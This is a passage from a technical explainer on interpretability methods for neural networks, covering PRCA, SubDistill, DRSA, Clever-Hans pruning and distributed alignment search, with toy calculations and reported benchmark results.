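A nonzero mean can also distort the result. Suppose the first activation had a mean of 3 instead of 0. This activation would still not affect the output, but the average of $a_1 c_2$ would be 3, and the top eigenvector would be about $(0.61, 0.79, 0)$, which is tilted 38 degrees towards that activation. Many layers end with $\max(0, t)$, so their activations are never negative and usually have positive means. Subtracting the mean first would remove the tilt in this example.

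### When relevance cancels

If the output is instead $y = 2a_2$, the context vector is $(0, 2, 0)$ for every input. The relevance of the second axis is $2a_2$, which is positive for half of the inputs and negative for the other half, and its average is zero. Every entry of $M$ is then zero, so PRCA can't rank any direction above another, even though the output depends only on $a_2$. The squared slopes in the gradient outer product can't cancel, so it still gives the second axis an eigenvalue of 4.

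PRCA measures net evidence for an output, so a direction that strongly raises the score on some inputs and strongly lowers it on others may rank no higher than a direction with no effect.

We can avoid this problem by choosing which inputs to use. If we keep only the inputs for which $2a_2$ is positive, the second diagonal entry rises from 0 to 3.19 and PRCA finds the right axis again. Fitting PRCA to one class at a time, as Chormai and colleagues do, has a similar effect, because the score for a class is usually high on its own images. But the subspace then describes why the network recognises, say, zebras in pictures of zebras, and may leave out the features that lead the network to reject other pictures.

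### Testing the subspaces by removing parts of the image

Chormai and colleagues tested PRCA on two versions of VGG16 and on NFNet-F0, all trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and on a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes from Places365. For each of 50 ImageNet classes and seven scene classes, they took 10,000 pairs of activation and context vectors from random locations in the images.

They evaluated the subspaces by patch-flipping, which works as follows:

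1. Compute the relevance of the subspace for a new image and propagate it back to the pixels, which gives a heatmap.
2. Divide the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and rank them by relevance.
3. Remove the patches from most to least relevant, filling each gap with an estimate from the surrounding pixels.
4. Record the network's score for the class as patches disappear, and compute the area under this curve.

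If the ranking is good, the score drops early and the area is small, so lower numbers are better. The comparison methods were the top PCA direction, the single most relevant neuron, a random direction and the whole layer without any projection. All subspaces had one dimension:

| Network and attribution method | PRCA | PCA | Best neuron | Random | No projection | Largest error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
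| VGG16 (TorchVision), LRP | 5.36 | 7.92 | 7.67 | 9.28 | 5.97 | 0.30 |
| VGG16 (NetDissect), LRP | 4.91 | 6.45 | 6.81 | 8.22 | 4.98 | 0.28 |
| NFNet-F0, LRP | 3.84 | 6.64 | 4.55 | 5.46 | 3.75 | 0.10 |
| VGG16 (TorchVision), Shapley | 5.75 | 6.07 | 7.30 | 8.82 | 5.30 | 0.29 |
| VGG16 (NetDissect), Shapley | 5.56 | 5.85 | 6.93 | 8.06 | 4.98 | 0.27 |
| ResNet18, LRP | 3.80 | 3.89 | 3.98 | 4.81 | 3.60 | 0.42 |

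PRCA had the best score of any one-dimensional subspace in all six set-ups. With LRP on the three ImageNet networks, its lead over PCA was many times the error bar. On NFNet-F0, PCA did worse than a random direction. PCA's top direction there had an average relevance of −2.2, so its heatmaps probably highlighted evidence against the class.

The other three results are much weaker. With Shapley values, the lead over PCA was about the size of the error bar, and on ResNet18 it was 0.09, with an error bar of up to 0.42. Every method was tested on the same classes, so comparing them class by class might show a clearer difference, but these figures aren't enough to establish one.

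Surprisingly, one direction did better than the whole layer on the first VGG16. Chormai and colleagues suggest that the rest of the layer contains negative relevance, which hides mildly relevant parts of the image. In that network, total relevance averaged 13.6 for the top PRCA direction and 11.5 for the whole layer, so the remaining directions must have had a negative total, which fits this explanation. The top PCA direction averaged 1.8. But the top PRCA direction was clearly better than the whole layer in only one of the six set-ups, and the whole layer gave the better ranking in four.

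### What these scores depend on

Patch-flipping uses the subspace only to set the order in which to remove patches, and the network keeps all of its activations throughout. A low score therefore shows that tracing back from the subspace to the image finds parts that the output depends on, but it doesn't show that the network could make its prediction from the subspace alone.

Removing patches also creates unnatural images. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) showed on VGG16 that this causes part of the drop in score, which is not due only to the loss of useful pixels. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found that the shape of the removed region can also reveal information. For example, a network may still recognise a bird from a bird-shaped hole. Results also vary with what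 fills the gaps, so *MambaLIFT* (2026) repeats its main test with blurred pixels instead of a plain average colour. Chormai and colleagues treated all methods alike and chose a filling procedure meant to reduce such effects, but they report results for only that one procedure.

The attribution method matters too. Before testing PRCA, the PRCA paper compared attribution methods by patch-flipping on ordinary heatmaps, where a lower score is better. On the first VGG16, Shapley sampling scored 4.91, LRP 5.78, integrated gradients 6.18 and gradient × input 7.08, compared with 8.32 for a random order. The paper then used only Shapley sampling and LRP, so it isn't clear how well PRCA's heatmaps would do with plain gradients. For NFNet-F0, it used $\gamma = 0.1$ even though 0.01 scored slightly better, because the heatmaps looked less noisy with 0.1.

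These networks are all image classifiers from about 2014 to 2021. Similar context vectors exist for language models. *RelP* (2025) replaces gradients with LRP coefficients when estimating how much each component of a language model matters, and reports that its estimates agree more closely with the results of actually swapping activations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes this score as the inner product of two vectors: the difference between a component's activations on two inputs, and a gradient computed with modified rules. One could put the same two vectors into the matrix $M$, with the difference in place of $a$, to look for relevant subspaces in a language model.

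### Manipulated explanations

Someone can slightly alter an image to change its heatmap to almost anything they choose, while the image looks the same and gets the same classification. For each of 50 photographs of Tibetan terriers, Chormai and colleagues searched for a small perturbation that would make the LRP heatmap resemble that of a random image from another class. The manipulated heatmaps were closer to these targets than to the original heatmaps.

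They then kept only the relevance that passed through the top PRCA direction, which they had fitted on 500 unaltered terrier images. The resulting heatmaps were closer to the originals than to the targets, while the positive part of the remaining relevance looked much like the targets. When they kept more PRCA directions, the targets reappeared in the heatmaps. The manipulation had therefore worked mostly through other directions in the layer.

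This small test covered one class and one layer of VGG16, and it did not compare the PRCA subspace with another one-dimensional subspace. The layer has 512 dimensions, so restricting the heatmap to any one fixed direction removes most of the attacker's freedom, and the top PCA direction might have resisted the attack too. An attacker who knew about the projection could also have targeted the PRCA heatmap directly.

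### SubDistill

In *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (January 2026), Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues adapted PRCA to help train a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher" on just a few of the teacher's classes, such as different wading birds. The student has less capacity than the teacher, so it helps to know which parts of the teacher's layers matter for those classes.

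They first ran a more direct test of the original method than patch-flipping. They projected the activations in a late layer of ResNet18 onto the top PRCA directions, passed the result through the rest of the network and measured how well the network distinguished types of domestic cat. Accuracy rose as they added directions, levelled off, and reached its original value only once they included directions with negative eigenvalues. The two cat classes with the largest margins over their rivals reached reasonable accuracy, while the others stayed near zero. A subspace with a lot of positive relevance can therefore be inadequate for the network's task.

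Their version makes three changes. The first is to subtract the mean from the activations, $\tilde a = a - \mu$, which avoids the tilt described earlier. The second is to explain a margin instead of a single class score:

$$\Delta = \log \frac{p(j^* \mid x)}{p(j^\dagger \mid x)},$$

where $j^*$ is the class that the teacher ranks first for the input $x$ and $j^\dagger$ is the class it ranks second. The margin equals the difference between the two class scores. A direction that raises both scores equally may have a high relevance for one of them, but it doesn't help to choose between the classes and has no effect on $\Delta$. The context vector $c$ is now simply the gradient of $\Delta$.

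The third change adds two terms to the objective. For a single direction $u$, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[(u^\top \tilde a)(u^\top c)] + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[(u^\top \tilde a)^2] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[(u^\top c)^2].$$

The first term is the relevance, the second is the variance that PCA maximises, and the third is the sensitivity that the average gradient outer product measures. The solution is again an eigenproblem, with the matrix

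$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde a c^\top + c \tilde a^\top] + \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde a \tilde a^\top] + 2\beta\,\mathbb{E}[cc^\top].$$

The extra terms ensure that no direction has a negative score. If $g = u^\top \tilde a$ and $h = u^\top c$, we can rewrite the score for one input as

$$gh + \frac{g^2}{\beta} + \beta h^2 = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(g + \frac{\beta h}{2}\Big)^2 + \frac{3}{4}\beta h^2 ,$$

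which is never below zero. Directions with strong evidence against a class therefore no longer end up at the bottom of the ranking. With this version, the network recovered its full accuracy on the cats with about 100 dimensions.

The weight $\beta$ controls the balance between activations and response. As it approaches zero, the method becomes PCA, and when it is very large, the gradients dominate. By default, $\beta$ is the square root of the ratio of the activations' total variance to the context vectors' average squared length. This is equivalent to rescaling both to the same overall size and setting $\beta = 1$.

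In the toy layer, with $y = 2\max(0, a_2)$ in place of the margin, the activations have a total variance of 14 and the squared context vectors average 2, so $\beta = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$. The three axes then score as follows:

- The first scores $9/2.65 \approx 3.4$, all of it from variance.
- The second scores $0.80 + 1/2.65 + 2 \times 2.65 \approx 6.5$, mostly from sensitivity.
- The third scores $4/2.65 \approx 1.5$, again from variance.

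The method correctly picks the second axis. But the first axis ranks above it when $\beta$ falls below about 1.8, and the second axis ranks last when $\beta$ falls below about 1.0, as it does in PCA. A two-dimensional subspace would include the first axis even at the default setting.

The sensitivity term also compensates for the cancellation described earlier. With the output $2a_2$, the default $\beta$ is about 1.87 and the axes score about 4.8, 8.0 and 2.1, so the second axis ranks first even though its average relevance is still zero.

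### Does the relevant subspace help the student?

SubDistill, as they call the full method, trains the student to match the teacher's outputs and also, at up to four layers, the teacher's activations inside the chosen subspace. For each layer it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| V(a_S - \mu_S) - U^\top (a_T - \mu_T) \big\|^2 ,$$

where $S$ stands for the student and $T$ for the teacher. The matrix $U$ contains as many directions as the student's layer has dimensions, and $V$ is a rotation that the training learns along with the student.

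Chormai and colleagues compared SubDistill with four other ways of training a student. On ImageNet, they used three sets of classes and three pairs of networks, including one pair of transformers. SubDistill was the most accurate in eight of the nine cases and 0.2 percentage points behind in the ninth. The largest gain was for trucks, with a wide ResNet as teacher and a network designed for mobile phones as student. The student trained with SubDistill reached 89.1%, compared with 78.4% for the best alternative and 93.6% for the teacher. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, SubDistill won all six comparisons. The hardest CIFAR-100 task was telling apart kinds of people, such as girls and women. With a ResNet18 as teacher, SubDistill reached 60.9% on this task, compared with 52.9% for the best alternative and 62.0% for the teacher.

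However, the choice of subspace seems to account for little of SubDistill's lead. Replacing the PRCA subspace with an ordinary PCA subspace, with everything else unchanged, lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.6 points in five of six tasks and raised it by 2.0 points in the sixth, domestic cats. Even using random directions lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on average. By contrast, not subtracting the student's mean activation lowered it by 3.4 to 13.2 points. Most of the lead therefore probably comes from a training objective that is easier to optimise.

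PCA may do so well partly because it has some information about the task, since the activations come only from images of the classes that the student has to learn. Among photographs of wading birds, much of the variance may well come from differences between the birds. A PCA on photographs of all kinds of things would be a harder test of what the model's response adds. Chormai and colleagues conclude that the best $\beta$ may depend on how the chosen classes differ from the teacher's other classes.

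In a February 2026 follow-up, *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, Chormai, Müller and Montavon studied students trained on misleading data. They pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of the bird photographs. In the training images each kind of bird had its own digit, but in the test images the digits were random, so a student that had learned to rely on the digits would fail.

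With digits in half of the images, SubDistill students scored 92 to 93% for all three pairs of networks. The best alternative scored about the same for the ResNet18 pair but only 75 to 77% for the other two. With digits in every image, SubDistill students scored 86%, 67% and 58%, and the best alternatives scored 62%, 32% and 29%, where guessing would give 20%. Occlusion tests showed that SubDistill students relied more on the bird and less on the digit.

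The researchers tuned all the methods on validation images with random digits, an advantage that someone with only the misleading data wouldn't have. They also didn't repeat the comparison with PCA or random directions. The PRCA subspace might protect the student because the teacher's choice between birds should hardly depend on a digit, but matching the teacher's layers in any reasonable subspace might work equally well.

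## Splitting a prediction into several relevant subspaces

PRCA returns one subspace for a prediction, even when several separate features can each lead to it. Suppose a layer has two activations and the score for "basketball" is $y = a_1 + a_2$. The first activation responds to a ball and the second to a court. Half of the images show only a ball, with $a = (4, 0)$, and the other half show only a court, with $a = (0, 4)$. With gradient × input, the context vector is $(1, 1)$ for every image. PRCA's top direction is then $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which has a relevance of 4 on every image, while the perpendicular direction has none. PRCA therefore merges the ball and the court into one direction.

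Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), which Chormai and colleagues introduced in the same paper as PRCA, looks for several subspaces at once. For the "basketball" score of a VGG16 network, they extracted four, whose heatmaps highlighted the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

### The objective

DRSA cuts a $D \times D$ orthogonal matrix into $K$ blocks, $U = (U_1 | \dots | U_K)$, so the subspaces are perpendicular and together fill the activation space. For block $k$ and data point $n$, it keeps only the positive part of the relevance:

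$$R^+_{k,n} = \max\big(0,\; (U_k^\top a_n)^\top (U_k^\top c_n)\big).$$

It then combines these numbers with two generalised means, first over the data points and then over the blocks:

$$\max_{U^\top U = I}\; M^{0.5}_{k}\Big[ M^{2}_{n}\big[ R^+_{k,n} \big] \Big], \qquad M^p[x_1, \dots, x_m] = \Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} x_i^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 2$, large values count more in the mean, so it acts as a soft maximum. A block with relevances of 4 and 0 on two images scores 2.83, while one with 2 and 2 scores 2. The mean therefore favours subspaces that are highly relevant for some images and irrelevant for others.

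With $p = 0.5$, small values matter more, so the mean acts as a soft minimum. Two blocks that score 4 and 0 get a combined score of 1, while blocks that score 2 and 2 get 2. This discourages solutions that concentrate all the relevance in one block.

In the basketball example, giving each activation its own block produces relevances of $(4, 0)$ for one block and $(0, 4)$ for the other. Both blocks score 2.83, and so does the whole split. PRCA's direction and its perpendicular have relevances of $(4, 4)$ and $(0, 0)$, so those blocks score 4 and 0, and the whole split scores 1. No other rotation scores higher than 2.83, so DRSA separates the ball from the court.

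The same balancing can favor the wrong subspaces if a prediction has only one cause. In the three-activation layer, where the output is $2\max(0, a_2)$, three one-dimensional blocks along the original axes score 0.16, because only the second has any relevance. Rotating the first two axes by 45 degrees raises the score to 0.83. When $a_2$ is positive, the relevances of the two rotated blocks are $a_2 + a_1$ and $a_2 - a_1$. Both blocks therefore receive part of the relevance of $a_2$, and the irrelevant first activation adds large positive values to both. DRSA removes its negative contributions by discarding negative relevance. PRCA finds the right axis in this layer, so it is the safer choice when there may be only one relevant direction.

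### The algorithm and its relation to ICA

PRCA only requires the eigenvectors of one matrix, but the DRSA objective has no closed-form solution. Chormai and colleagues optimise it as follows:

1. Rescale the activations and the context vectors to a standard overall size.
2. Start with a random orthogonal matrix $U$.
3. Move $U$ a small step along the gradient of the objective.
4. Replace $U$ by $U(U^\top U)^{-1/2}$, the closest orthogonal matrix, since the gradient step usually breaks orthogonality.
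5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 5,000 iterations.
6. Run the whole search from three random starts and keep the solution with the highest objective.

On one graphics card, this took about 10 minutes for a layer with 512 activations and an hour for one with 1,536.

Propagating each block's relevance back to the pixels then gives $K$ heatmaps. As with any split that fills the space, the blocks' relevances add up to the layer's total. With gradient × input or LRP, the $K$ heatmaps also add up to the ordinary heatmap at each pixel, under mild assumptions. With integrated gradients or Shapley values, Chormai and colleagues use an approximation that preserves only the overall total.

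The objective is closely related to independent component analysis. Suppose we replace the context vector with the activation vector, use one-dimensional blocks $u_k$, and change the exponent 0.5 to 2. We also whiten the activations, meaning that we centre them and rescale them so that every direction has variance 1. The relevance of a block becomes $(u_k^\top a)^2$, and the objective becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} \mathbb{E}\big[(u_k^\top a)^4\big]} .$$

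For a coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1, the expectation is its kurtosis plus 3. Kurtosis is 0 for a Gaussian and high for a coordinate that is usually near 0 but occasionally very large. DRSA therefore reduces to a standard form of ICA. Without whitening, one block could take most of the relevance, so DRSA normally uses 0.5.

### What the model's response adds

Chormai and colleagues also ran a version of the search, called DSA, that changes the objective only by replacing the context vectors with activations. Comparing DSA with DRSA shows how much the model's response contributes.

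They used the same networks and classes as for PRCA, with four subspaces of equal size. They adapted patch-flipping to several heatmaps by removing, at each step, the most relevant remaining patches according to each of the four heatmaps. Lower scores are again better.

Two of the comparison methods use human labels. NetDissect matches each neuron to an annotated concept, such as a texture or an object part, by checking where in the image the neuron responds strongly. Interpretable basis decomposition (IBD) uses the weights of classifiers trained on annotated concepts.

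| Network and attribution method | DRSA | DSA | NetDissect | IBD | Random subspaces | No split | Largest error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (TorchVision), LRP | 2.81 | 3.20 | 3.36 | – | 4.07 | 5.97 | 0.20 |
| VGG16 (NetDissect), LRP | 2.53 | 2.80 | 3.03 | – | 3.47 | 4.98 | 0.16 |
| NFNet-F0, LRP | 1.96 | 1.96 | – | – | 3.39 | 3.75 | 0.08 |
| VGG16 (TorchVision), Shapley | 2.52 | 2.76 | 3.30 | – | 2.96 | 5.54 | 0.25 |
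| VGG16 (NetDissect), Shapley | 2.45 | 2.64 | 3.03 | – | 2.78 | 5.20 | 0.21 |
| ResNet18, LRP | 2.16 | 2.40 | – | 2.57 | 3.23 | 3.60 | 0.40 |

Using the model's response helped most on the two VGG16 networks with LRP, where it lowered the score by 0.39 and 0.27. It made no difference on NFNet-F0, and in the other three setups the gain was no larger than the largest error bar. On the first VGG16, DSA already achieved about 70% of DRSA's improvement over random subspaces.

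As with SubDistill, the activation-only version sees only images from the relevant class, so the comparison may understate the benefit of the response.

Even random subspaces did much better than an unsplit heatmap. This may be because patches chosen using four different heatmaps cover several parts of an object, so removing them leaves the network with less of the object to recognise. The random subspaces also beat NetDissect in both tests with Shapley values, so using labels doesn't guarantee a useful split.

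NetDissect was at some disadvantage here because Chormai and colleagues assigned a concept to every neuron instead of applying its usual threshold, which leaves out neurons that match no concept well. In the layer they used in the first VGG16, they assigned 114 different concepts, only 51 of which passed the threshold.

A second measure, separability, favours DRSA more clearly. If $R_{pk}$ is the relevance of patch $p$ through subspace $k$, it is the average over images of

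$$\sum_p \max_k R_{pk} \;-\; \max_k \sum_p R_{pk} .$$

On the first VGG16 with LRP, DRSA scored 7.24, DSA 5.03, and random subspaces 2.16. On NFNet-F0, where patch-flipping gave a tie, DRSA scored 1.94 and DSA 1.13.

This measure gives a high score only when the concepts appear in different parts of the image, which is a serious weakness. If two subspaces have relevances of $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$ on two patches, the separability is $8 - 4 = 4$. If both have $(2, 2)$, it is $4 - 4 = 0$, even if one subspace represents the colour of an animal's coat and the other its texture. Patch-flipping has a similar bias, since two heatmaps that highlight the same place lead to the removal of the same patches. Neither score would show whether DRSA had separated two properties of the same object, and both would be hard to apply to a language model, where a single token can contribute to several concepts.

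### Watermarks on cartons

Classifiers sometimes rely on a feature that merely accompanies a class in the training data. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. Many of ImageNet's carton photographs have a watermark in Chinese characters, and earlier work showed that the first VGG16 uses this watermark as evidence for "carton".

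Chormai and colleagues split the carton score into four subspaces and found that one of them highlighted the watermark. They then labelled 100 other training images by hand, 42 of which had the watermark, and used the relevance of that subspace to detect the watermark with an AUC of 0.909.

For comparison, clustering the images by their ordinary heatmaps gave a score of 0.842 for the best of four clusters. With only 100 images, the standard errors are roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so the difference from DRSA's score could be due to chance. The watermark usually appears in the middle of the picture, which makes clustering easier. DRSA might have a larger advantage if the watermark's position varied more.

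They also used the subspace to correct the classifier. Subtracting all of its relevance would remove legitimate evidence too, so they subtracted only the amount above its average on carton images:

$$y_{\text{refined}} = y - \max\big(0,\; R_k - \mathbb{E}[R_k]\big).$$

The test set contained images of cartons and four similar classes, such as crates and envelopes. Pasting watermarks onto 25% of the images in the other four classes lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. The correction recovered 3.6 percentage points, while retraining the network's last layer on watermarked images recovered 4.8. On clean images, the corrected network did about as well as the original.

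Retraining worked slightly better, but unlike DRSA, it required the researchers to create watermarked training images and decide how many to include. DRSA still required someone to recognise the watermark in the heatmaps, and the researchers already knew it was there. Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects would be a harder test.

### Features shared between butterflies

A second case study fitted eight subspaces to NFNet-F0's activations for six kinds of butterfly at once. Chormai and colleagues matched a subspace to a class if the 75th percentile of its relevance within the class exceeded the 85th percentile of its relevance across all the butterflies. Six subspaces matched one class each and the other two matched two each, for a total of ten matches.

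One shared subspace responded to yellow surfaces, which count as evidence for both ringlets and sulphurs. The other responded to white dots, which monarchs and admirals share. A subspace for black and orange texture distinguished the monarchs, and one for a prominent orange pattern distinguished the admirals. An ordinary heatmap would highlight the wings without separating these features. These descriptions come from inspecting heatmaps, and editing the dots or colours in the photographs would test them better.

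### Choosing the number and shape of the subspaces

The user has to choose the number of subspaces, $K$. Chormai and colleagues tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the VGG16 networks, and DRSA beat DSA in most cases, but these tests don't show which number is right. With $K = 4$ and 512 activations, each block has 128 dimensions, which is probably far more than a single concept needs. The split for "zebra", one of the cleanest, had one subspace each for the body, the legs and the top of the body, but the fourth contained a mix of other features.

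Requiring subspaces to be perpendicular is also restrictive. If a layer stores two concepts at 60 degrees to each other, no two perpendicular directions can match both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, criticizes PCA for this because the underlying features often correlate or overlap. The criticism applies equally to DRSA. Chormai and colleagues adapted the relevance formula to IBD's directions, which aren't perpendicular. But the adapted formula doesn't guarantee, as DRSA does, that no subspace gets negative relevance when the context vector is a positive multiple of the activations.

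Perpendicular directions can still be useful. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) starts with directions for labelled concepts and makes them perpendicular, which isolates the concepts better in the heatmaps.

The result also depends on the starting point, because the objective can have several local maxima. Keeping the best of three runs helps find a high score, but two quite different splits may score almost equally well. Researchers should therefore check that the subspaces reappear in other runs before naming them.

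DRSA also gives each subspace its own share of the output, but a prediction may depend on a combination, such as a ball together with a court. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) instead calculates the relevance of logical formulas about the input features.

Another extension, *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026), relates the relevance of neurons in different layers. It divides a total relevance of 1 among all paths through the network that contain one neuron per layer. The joint relevance of two neurons is the summed relevance of all paths that contain both. If a neuron in a late layer has a relevance of 0.4, and its joint relevance with an earlier neuron is 0.3, then three quarters of its relevance passes through the earlier neuron.

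Xiong and colleagues used this method on VGG16 and found interacting groups of neurons that an analysis of one layer could miss. They worked with neurons rather than learned directions, but one can write DRSA's blocks as an extra layer that doesn't change the network's predictions, so the same calculation should work for subspaces. SubDistill, by Chormai and colleagues, is the most direct successor to the original paper, but it uses PRCA's single subspace per layer instead of DRSA.

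### Pruning unused directions

DRSA can't reveal a shortcut if none of the available images trigger it. Someone who downloads a classifier might have only watermark-free photographs of cartons, and every heatmap would look fine. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) addresses this problem by weakening whatever the model doesn't use on the clean images.

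Take a weight $w$ that connects an activation $a$ to a neuron in the next layer, and let $d$ measure how the output responds to that neuron. For gradient × input, the relevance that passes through the connection is $awd$. The method chooses a new weight by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(awd - aw_{\text{old}}d)^2 + \lambda (wd)^2\big]$$

over the clean images. The first term keeps the explanations close to the original ones. The second makes the network less sensitive to the activation, including at values that the clean images never produce. Setting the derivative to zero gives

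$$w = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2d^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a^2d^2] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[d^2]}\; w_{\text{old}} .$$

If $a$ and $d$ are independent, $d$ cancels out and the factor becomes $\mathbb{E}[a^2]/(\mathbb{E}[a^2] + \lambda)$. A single neuron may encode both a legitimate feature and a shortcut, so a second version, PCA-EGEM, shrinks the centred activations along their principal components instead. With $\lambda = 1$, a component with variance 9 keeps 90% of its size, while one with variance 0.01 keeps about 1%.

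The derivation starts with the model's response, but the final rule uses only activations and has the same weakness as PCA. In the three-activation layer with $\lambda = 1$, the irrelevant first activation keeps 90% of its size, while the second, which the output depends on, keeps only half.

Linhardt and colleagues tested the method with up to 700 clean images per class, then added the shortcut to every test image:

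- **Handwritten digits.** The original network had learned to associate a small mark in the corner with the digit 8, and lost about 30% of its accuracy when every digit had the mark. Pruning removed almost all of this loss, but so did simpler remedies such as retraining.
- **Skin lesions.** Coloured patches were the shortcut. PCA-EGEM was the only method that improved accuracy on patched images by more than 10 percentage points, and it kept its accuracy on clean ones. Retraining on clean images hardly helped with the patches.
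- **Cartons.** PCA-EGEM was the most robust method in two of three tasks with watermarks and web addresses. Retraining did better at telling cartons from envelopes.
- **Mountain bikes.** The shortcut was a grey frame around the picture, and it had only a small effect on the original network. None of the methods improved accuracy on framed images.

Clean images can't be used to determine how much pruning will remove an unknown shortcut, so Linhardt and colleagues chose the strongest pruning that lowered validation accuracy by at most 5%. They also found that pruning based on small samples often lowered accuracy on clean images, because the method can't distinguish shortcuts from rare but useful features that happen to be missing from the sample, and prunes both.

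## Finding subspaces by swapping activations: distributed alignment search

Relevance scores and gradients estimate how much a subspace matters to an output. Researchers can test this more directly by changing the activation's component in the subspace and running the rest of the network. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses this test as a training objective. It looks for a subspace where replacing one input's component with another's changes the output as a hypothesised algorithm predicts.

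Suppose a language model adds numbers column by column and represents the digit carried from the units to the tens. The carried digit is a causal variable, a quantity that later steps of the algorithm depend on. It is 0 in 47 + 32 = 79 and 1 in 47 + 35 = 82. If we copied only the carried digit from the second sum into the first, the algorithm would give 89.

With an interchange intervention, which many researchers call activation patching, we try to do this inside the network. We run the model on the first sum (the base input), replace part of its activations with the same part from a run on the second sum (the source input), and read the new answer. An answer of 89 is evidence that the replaced part carries the digit, while 82 would mean we had copied too much.

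### Training a rotation

Early interchange interventions replaced whole neurons or layers, so they could miss a variable that the network spreads over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS to find such variables:

1. Write down an algorithm that solves the task, and choose one of its variables.
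2. Draw many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, run the algorithm on the base input with the chosen variable set to its value for the source input, and record the output.
3. Run the network on both inputs, collect the activation vectors at one layer, and multiply both by the same orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates the space.
4. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector, rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
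5. Compare the network's output with the output from step 2, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent to bring the two closer. The network's own weights stay fixed.

If the columns of $U$ are the first $k$ rows of $R$, steps 3 and 4 amount to

$$a_{\text{new}} = a_{\text{base}} + UU^\top (a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{base}}).$$

The part of the base vector perpendicular to the subspace doesn't change. When there are several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) adds one more block for activity that has no effect on behaviour.

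The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the proportion of $N$ pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{network}_n^{\text{swap}} = \text{algorithm}_n^{\text{swap}}\,\big].$$

Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network that computes "P and Q" to show why the rotation matters. Its hidden layer rotates the point (P, Q) by 20 degrees, where P and Q are each 0 or 1. The network outputs "true" if the two hidden activations add up to more than 1.8. With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source, copying P from the source should change the answer from false to true. But replacing the first neuron's activation gives a sum of only 1.54, so the answer stays false. If we first undo the rotation, the first coordinate is P itself. Swapping that coordinate and rotating back gives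 a sum of 1.88, so the answer becomes true.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a single quantity in the three-activation layer determines the output $y = 2\max(0, a_2)$. The base activations are $(3, 1, 2)$, which give an output of 2, and the source activations are $(-1, 4, -3)$, which give 8. Replacing the first or third base activation with its source value leaves the output at 2, while replacing the second raises it to 8, as the hypothesis predicts. With $k = 1$, DAS therefore finds the second axis, whereas a probe for the labelled concept finds the third.

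DAS uses both labels and responses. The labels are the values of the causal variable and the outputs that follow from them. The hypothesised algorithm computes both, so nobody has to annotate inputs by hand. The response is the network's output after an actual swap, which can be a much larger change than a gradient can describe. But DAS requires someone to state an algorithm precisely enough to compute what every swap should do, whereas PRCA needs only an output to explain.

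### What a perfect score leaves open

In their first experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to classify whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The correct answer is yes for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but no for (A, B, C, C). They hypothesised that the network first computes whether each pair is equal and then compares the results. In the first of three layers, DAS reached an IIA of up to 1.00 for this hypothesis, while the best groups of neurons from a brute-force search reached 0.60 and guessing would give 0.50. These scores were measured on the training pairs, but the same training gave an IIA of only about 0.50 in that layer for a rival hypothesis, that the layer stores the identity of the first object.

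The researchers then trained a second rotation inside the subspace for "the left pair is equal", to test whether it could swap the first object's identity separately. It could not (0.51), so this subspace seems to encode the relation itself.

The same check gave a very different result for a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 for the variable "the first word entails the second". But a second rotation inside that subspace could swap the identity of the first word with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The subspace therefore stored the two words, and swapping both words also swaps the relation between them. Even when an IIA of 1.00 shows that swaps work as predicted, the subspace may contain the information needed to compute the variable rather than the variable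 itself.

DAS can also succeed by chance in a wide layer. Geiger and colleagues ran it on networks with random weights, which do no better than guessing on the equality task. DAS training did not raise IIA in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input, because a wider layer has more random effects for DAS to exploit.

### Boundless DAS

The user of DAS has to choose $k$, and trying every possible size is too slow for a layer with thousands of dimensions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made the size learnable in a version called Boundless DAS. It gives each rotated coordinate $i$ a weight $m_i$ between 0 and 1. For a single variable, this is essentially

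$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{b - i}{\beta}\right), \qquad a_{\text{new}} = R^\top\big[(1 - m)\circ R\,a_{\text{base}} + m \circ R\,a_{\text{source}}\big],$$

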